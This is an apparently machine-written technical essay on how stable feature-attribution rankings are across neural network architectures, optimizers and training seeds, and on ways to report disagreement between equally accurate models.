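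The disagreements that Albini and colleagues found therefore imply that some attributions differ, unless the baseline forecasts cancel out those disagreements, but they do not show how often the rankings differ.

### A design that separates architecture from training

To separate the sources of disagreement, researchers could train every architecture with every optimizer and repeat each combination with many seeds. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Cortesi and colleagues trained such a set of networks, 156 in all. If someone ranked the lags in all of them with the same SHAP algorithm, baseline and test windows, they could sort the pairs of networks as follows:

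| Architecture | Optimizer | Pairs of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 936 |
| Same | Different | 2,028 |
| Different | Same | 3,042 |
| Different | Different | 6,084 |

The 936 pairs in the first row show how much rankings vary with the seed. Comparing their average rank correlation with that of the 3,042 pairs that share only an optimizer gives the effect of architecture. Comparing the same first-row average with that of the 2,028 pairs that share only an architecture gives the effect of the optimizer. The pairs are not independent, because each network appears in 155 of them. To compute their own intervals, Cortesi and colleagues left out one training run at a time rather than one pair.

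The effect of architecture may depend on the optimizer, so it should also be computed for each optimizer separately. The volatility study contains an example of this from a trading exercise. Each day, the researchers formed a portfolio from the fifth of shares with the highest predicted volatility, and measured how much of it changed from one day to the next. On the test period, the daily change was:

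| Architecture | Adam | Muon | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 15.4% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| CNN | 16.1% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

The CNN would require much more trading than the MLP when trained with Muon, but less when trained with SGD. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the seed may explain part of the pattern. If attribution rankings depended on the optimizer in the same way, a study with only one optimizer could reach a conclusion about architecture that another optimizer would reverse.

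Some factors cannot be held fixed across architectures. An LSTM and a Transformer can see the data in the same order, but they cannot start from the same weights because their sets of weights differ. The best learning rate also differs; in the volatility study, the tuned rate for Adam was about 18 times lower for the Transformer than for the other three architectures. Using one rate for all four would remove that difference but might leave some poorly trained. A factorial study can estimate the effect of choosing an architecture together with the settings that suit it, but it can't fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the settings.

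Retraining with new seeds also does not show how rankings would vary with different training data. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) separates variation due to the seed from variation due to the data by training with several seeds on each of several training sets. For time series, the training sets could be different historical periods, but a change in ranking might then reflect a real change in the series.

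The number of seeds also matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) splits variance in a similar way to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which extract features from the internal activity of language models. For two benchmark scores, the choice of autoencoder variant accounted for only 9 and 10 percent of the variance, and most of the rest came from the seed and the point in training. The paper estimates the variant effect as the variance of the variants' averages, which still contains some seed noise when there are few seeds. For the same reason, an estimate of the architecture effect from two or three runs would be too high unless the researchers subtracted that noise.

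Albini and colleagues have already trained networks for much of this design, using ten seeds and the same two learning rates for every architecture, but Adam was their only optimizer. For Bitcoin alone they trained 2,800 models, of which 173 were within 5 percent of the best error. Ranking the inputs of only those 173 could leave some architectures with many runs and others with one or none. An analysis would need enough runs of each architecture to measure variation between seeds, even if some fell outside the 5 percent margin.

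## What stability across models should require, and how to report it

A factorial study could measure how much of the disagreement between rankings comes from architecture. Whether that disagreement is a problem depends on what people want to learn from a ranking. A scientist may want to know which inputs drive a process, while an auditor may want to know which inputs one lending model uses.

### Claims about the data and claims about a model

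Suppose two equally accurate forecasters rank their inputs differently. On what might be called the data view, neither ranking can support a claim about the data. The data are the same, so the difference must come from the choice of model, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, therefore advise researchers to "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree".

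Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses two correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, each feature could rank first about half the time. The main reason a lender gives for refusing a loan would then depend on the random seed.

On the model view, both rankings can be correct, because an attribution describes how a trained model uses its inputs, and these two models use them differently. If a utility's forecasting model relies on one of two temperature sensors, the engineers need to know which one, because a fault in that sensor will spoil the forecasts. It doesn't matter to them that another model would have relied on the other sensor.

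Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values fill in absent inputs without regard to the present ones, while observational values fill them in to fit the present ones. Only observational values can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

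Chen and colleagues tested the interventional and observational rankings on a task suited to each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso, a linear model that keeps only a few inputs. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes correlated with those the lasso kept.

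Observational values can bring different models' scores closer together without making their rankings agree. In the two-lag example, the models have weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). When both lags equal 1, the interventional values equal the weights. The observational values are about (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the two models' scores are almost the same but their rankings are still opposite.

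The data view fits research into what drives a process, such as which genes to test next or which weather variables affect demand. The model view fits debugging, sensor maintenance and audits of a deployed model. Some cases need both. Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated, because training with another seed could reverse the finding. This is a serious objection to an audit meant to cover a lender's whole training procedure. An audit of the model currently deciding applications can still be right about that model, but the lender would have to repeat it after every retraining.

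### A definition that someone can test

When a ranking is used to make claims about the data, it is stable across a set of architectures if equally accurate models put inputs with clearly different attribution scores in the same order, regardless of architecture or seed. Testing this requires several conditions to hold.

All the models need the same inputs, test windows, attribution method, baseline values and payoff. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational Wave Glitches* (Manoharan and Cleaver, 2026) compared nine neural networks with XGBoost on nine features of noise bursts in gravitational-wave detectors. The networks' median rank correlations with XGBoost ranged from −0.13 to 0.72. But it used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and Captum, a library of attribution methods, for the networks. This mismatch could have lowered all nine correlations, so even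 the −0.13 does not establish that the network and XGBoost use different features.

The models also need comparable accuracy, because an input will rank low in a model that has not learned to use it, for that reason alone. Researchers should decide how large a difference in accuracy to accept before they look at the rankings, since a wider margin admits more disagreement. They should also check accuracy on the windows they use for the attributions, because two models with equal errors over a year may have very different errors in January.

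Comparing two models' rankings means little unless each ranking is reliable. If two halves of the donors or sampled orders give different rankings for the same network, the analyst needs more donors or orders. If the ranking changes from one season to the next, as it did for some networks on Electricity, the analyst should report each season separately.

Agreement between architectures then needs a comparison with retraining. With ρ<sub>AA</sub>, ρ<sub>BB</sub> and ρ<sub>AB</sub> again as the average rank correlations within and between two architectures, the ratio

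$$\frac{\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}}$$

compares the observed agreement with a noise ceiling that includes randomness in training. A ρ<sub>AB</sub> of 0.45 gives a ratio of 0.9 if reruns of each architecture have a correlation of 0.5, so architecture adds little disagreement. The ratio is only 0.5 if the reruns have a correlation of 0.9. A high ratio is not enough for stability, however. If all three correlations are 0.2, the ratio is 1, but a ranking from any one model is still a poor guide to the next model's ranking. A study should therefore report the correlations as well as the ratio.

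Near-ties should not count as an order. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and computing, for each pair of inputs,

$$Z = \frac{\text{average difference in attribution}}{\text{standard deviation of the difference}/\sqrt{M}},$$

where *M* is the number of models. They treat the pair as tied if *Z* lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose input *a* outscores input *b* by 3, 4, 2, 5 and 1 in five LSTMs. Then *Z* is 4.2, and the LSTMs clearly rank *a* higher. If the differences in five Transformers are −2, 3, −1, 1 and −3, *Z* is −0.4. The average rankings of the two architectures are opposite, but the Transformers have no clear order that could contradict the LSTMs.

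The cut-off of 1.96 is too lenient for five models, where the usual *t*-test requires 2.78. A window of 96 lags has 4,560 pairs, so if all the lags were equally important, a 5 percent error rate would wrongly rank one lag above the other in about 228 of them. With hundreds of models, the test will separate inputs whose scores differ by a trivial amount, so it helps to decide in advance how large a gap has to be to matter.

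### The attribution method as part of the claim

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that no one can claim an explanation is stable without naming the attribution method. They trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, the two methods they used, both combine gradients with the network's internal feature maps. The scores below are the area that the two maps share, divided by the area that they cover together:

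| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes cannot explain the changes.

Their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. It covers two related methods and three networks of one broad type. It measures how each network's maps changed during training, not whether the networks agreed with one another. Fine-tuning also improved the networks, so some of the change may reflect learning. A method that highlights larger areas can also appear more stable, because larger maps overlap more by chance. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80 percent of an image would have an overlap of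 about 0.67.

Elangovan and Ting also answer the objection that attribution methods should be expected to disagree because they measure different things. They partly accept it and reply that this is why one method cannot support a general claim. Their reply is convincing, but it does not make a second method compulsory. A researcher can claim that permutation rankings agree between an LSTM and a Transformer without claiming anything about gradient rankings. Stability across architectures is a property of a set of models, a method and a dataset together.

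Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a general score, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI):

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

Here Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations that result from small changes. Each version of the index covers a different kind of change, such as input noise, duplicated features or shifts in the data. ERI-M compares training checkpoints or retrained models, and ERI-T compares neighbouring time steps.

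ERI-M could provide the retraining baseline for a comparison between architectures, but its values are hard to compare across studies. If the distance between attributions is in the units of the forecast, a typical change of 1 megawatt gives an ERI of 0.5, while the same change in kilowatts gives 0.001. The attributions therefore need a common scale before ERI-M is calculated. ERI-T can also penalise a correct explanation. If a forecaster relies on one unusual reading, that reading moves back by one lag at every step, so the attributions differ each time they are compared lag by lag. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as an addition to tests of faithfulness.

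### Direct and indirect effects in time

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* raises the more basic objection that most attribution scores cannot represent dependence over time. It requires that models making the same forecasts on all realistic data get the same attributions, and that an input score zero if the forecast does not depend on it once all the other inputs are known.

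The paper tests these conditions with a window of two readings and three models. One model uses only the later reading, and another uses both. The third would respond to the older reading if the usual relation between the two readings broke down, but on realistic data its forecasts are identical to those of the first. The older reading should therefore score zero, above zero, and zero. These were its scores under five of the methods:

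| Method | Uses later reading only | Uses both readings | Same forecasts as the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only Dynamask passes all three tests, but its value of 0.01 is a weak detection. The paper counts the same value as a false detection when another method produces it for the first model.

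Requiring equal attributions for equal forecasts would remove disagreements that come only from unrealistic masked inputs, which suits the data view. But it would also hide disagreements that the utility's engineers need to know about, since a broken sensor produces unrealistic inputs. When one reading determines the other exactly, as in the paper's third test, neither adds anything once the other is known. The zero-score condition would then require both to score zero, even though the forecast depends on them.

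The paper is inconsistent about the cause of the problem. Its abstract attributes the problem to how methods compute scores, while a later section attributes it to the use of one number per input, which cannot show which other inputs an effect passes through. The paper proposes a separate score for each combination of source channel, target channel and lag, but finding a method that satisfies both conditions in general remains an open problem. Until someone finds one, rankings of lags can still show whether two models respond alike to the same replacements, but they should not be used as evidence that an old reading affects the forecast directly.

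### Four ways to report many models

Suppose an analyst trains three architectures many times to forecast electricity load. The models are about equally accurate, and the table gives the average percentage rise in error when the analyst shuffles each input:

| Input | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hour's load | 40 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Temperature sensor 1 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 7.3 |
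| Temperature sensor 2 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Wind speed | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Humidity | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both sensors together | 20 | 19 | 22 | 20.3 |

One option is to report the range of models' reliance on each input. Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on an input as its error after shuffling that input divided by its original error, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the whole Rashomon set. For the three architectures in the table, reliance ranges from 1.30 to 1.40 for last hour's load and from 1.01 to 1.14 for sensor 2.

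The full range of reliance can be much wider than the range across a few trained models. In the two-lag example, the two models have reliances of 2.61 and 1.02 on the first lag. Among all linear models whose error is within 1 percent of the best, reliance on either lag ranges from about 1.0 to 3.9.

Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel models but describe the neural network calculation as an open problem. Sampling works well for some simpler model classes. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024), estimates from sampled models came close to the true range. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) also estimated the range from samples of 1, 5 and 25 percent of the trees. Those samples came from the Rashomon set itself, but ordinary training may reach only part of it, so a range from trained networks is best treated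 as a minimum.

Ranges can also help with a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues used them to study COMPAS, a proprietary system that estimates the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their own class relied on those variables as much as COMPAS did. Separate ranges don't show how a model's reliance on one input depends on its reliance on another. For example, the ranges in the table show that some model barely uses each sensor, but not that every model uses at least one of the two.

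A partial order keeps only the comparisons that hold in every model. In the table, these place last hour's load above everything else and wind above humidity, even though the ranges for wind and humidity overlap. No other pair has the same order in every model.

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five small neural networks trained on a function in which two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, play identical roles. For an example where both have the same value, the average attribution was 4.65 for *x*<sub>2</sub> and 3.90 for *x*<sub>1</sub>, so ranking by the average wrongly puts *x*<sub>2</sub> first. One network, the second most accurate of the five, reversed the order. The partial order doesn't rank these two inputs against each other but still ranks both above the other two.

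Requiring every model to agree produces an incomplete ranking, and how incomplete it is depends on how many models the analyst trains. If each model independently has a 2 percent chance of reversing a pair, five models will all give the usual order 90 percent of the time, but 50 models will do so only 36 percent of the time. Laberge and colleagues can search the entire set of good models for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, an analyst can only check agreement among networks that someone has trained.

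Grouping correlated inputs recovers part of the order. If the analyst shuffles both temperature sensors together, all three architectures rank load first, then temperature, wind and humidity. In the two-lag example, reliance on the pair ranges only from about 2.8 to 3.2 across the same set of models. Grouping loses the order within each group, so the engineers cannot use it to decide which sensor to maintain. Analysts should form the groups from the inputs' correlations before they see the attributions, because otherwise they could keep merging inputs until the disagreement disappeared.

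The fourth option is to average the attributions, which Caraker and colleagues offer as the way out of their impossibility theorem. Their method, DASH, averages absolute SHAP scores over independently trained models and reports ties between inputs that the models do not separate. In the table, sensor 1 leads sensor 2 by only 0.3 on average, and the difference ranges from 11 in the LSTM to −13 in the Transformer, so the two sensors should share a rank.

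On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, pairs of correlated features changed places in 18.7 percent of comparisons between single models and 3.7 percent between averages of 25 models. Recomputing the scores of one model on resampled data did not help, because it left the model itself unchanged. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5 percent, Caraker and colleagues estimate that the average needs about

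$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where Δ is the true gap between two attributions and σ is the standard deviation of their difference. A gap half as large as σ needs 11 models, while a gap of 0.15σ needs about 120.

An average may not describe any of the models it combines. The LSTM and the Transformer each rely almost entirely on one sensor, yet averages of 7.3 and 7 make it look as if they use both moderately. The average also depends on the mix of models. With 30 LSTMs and three Transformers, the ranking would mostly reflect the LSTMs unless the analyst weighted the architectures equally. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's scores next to the average, with a warning about instability.

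Averaging can satisfy both views if an organisation also averages the models' forecasts. When the payoff is the forecast, the average of the models' signed Shapley values equals the Shapley values of a combined model that averages their forecasts. This equality does not hold for averages of absolute scores or when the payoff is squared error. An organisation that deploys the combined model gets a steadier ranking that also describes the model in use. The combined network of Laberge and colleagues had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the best single network.

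### Fibre production and image ratings

Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, compared 21 models that predict average fibre diameter in electrospinning, a process that uses an electric field to draw a polymer solution into fine fibres. The data came from 96 experiments with four controlled inputs. Solution concentration ranked first in all 21 models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues call moderate agreement.

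That figure owes everything to concentration. If all the models put it first and ordered the other three inputs at random, the expected correlation would be 0.6. The published averages and standard deviations of the ranks imply these counts:

| Input | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution concentration | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Applied voltage | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
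| Distance to collector | 0 | 2 | 15 | 4 |

Flow rate and voltage mostly ranked either second or last, so a researcher with one model could easily conclude either that flow rate is the next input to adjust or that it hardly matters. The study classes concentration as robust and these two inputs as model-dependent.

The evidence for concentration's importance is stronger than the evidence against the other inputs. Tree ensembles explained nearly 90 percent of the variance, while neural networks were less accurate and less consistent. The researchers also used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for everything else. Both differences could make the rankings disagree, so it is more impressive that concentration ranked first in every model. Physics also supports this result, because concentration determines how viscous the solution is.

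Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared how well attribution maps agree within and across architectures for image networks. They used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images and trained ten versions of each. Within architectures, the average correlation between maps ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 with Grad-CAM, and LIME gave correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. Correlations across architectures were much lower for both methods.

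We would expect this pattern if architecture mattered more than retraining, but the design favours agreement within an architecture. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained part of each network fixed and retrained only a small output section, so all ten versions of a network shared the same internal features. Full retraining would probably have produced more variation. But they also averaged the ten Grad-CAM maps before comparing architectures, which removes noise and should have raised agreement across them. A third method, which masks patches of pixels, gave correlations near zero across most architectures. They did not measure its agreement within architectures because each image took hours, so the low correlations could also reflect noise.

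### Why models can agree and be wrong

Models can agree because they share an error. Of the six image networks, VGG16 and VGG19 were the pair that agreed most under both pixel masking and LIME, but their predictions mostly tracked image quality, which is strongly correlated with perceived authenticity. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of quality, these two networks predicted authenticity worst, with correlations between predicted and actual authenticity of only 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four.

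The two networks also have nearly the same design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between, say, a Transformer and a convolutional network. But even different architectures can learn the same shortcut when they train on the same data. Suppose nurses measure a patient's lactate more often once they suspect sepsis. An LSTM, a TCN and a Transformer might all rank the timing of lactate tests first and predict well, although the timing reflects the nurses' suspicion and not the patient's biology. The ranking would be stable across all three models and still mislead a researcher looking for early signs of sepsis. To find such an error, the researcher would need data from a hospital that measures lactate on a fixed schedule.
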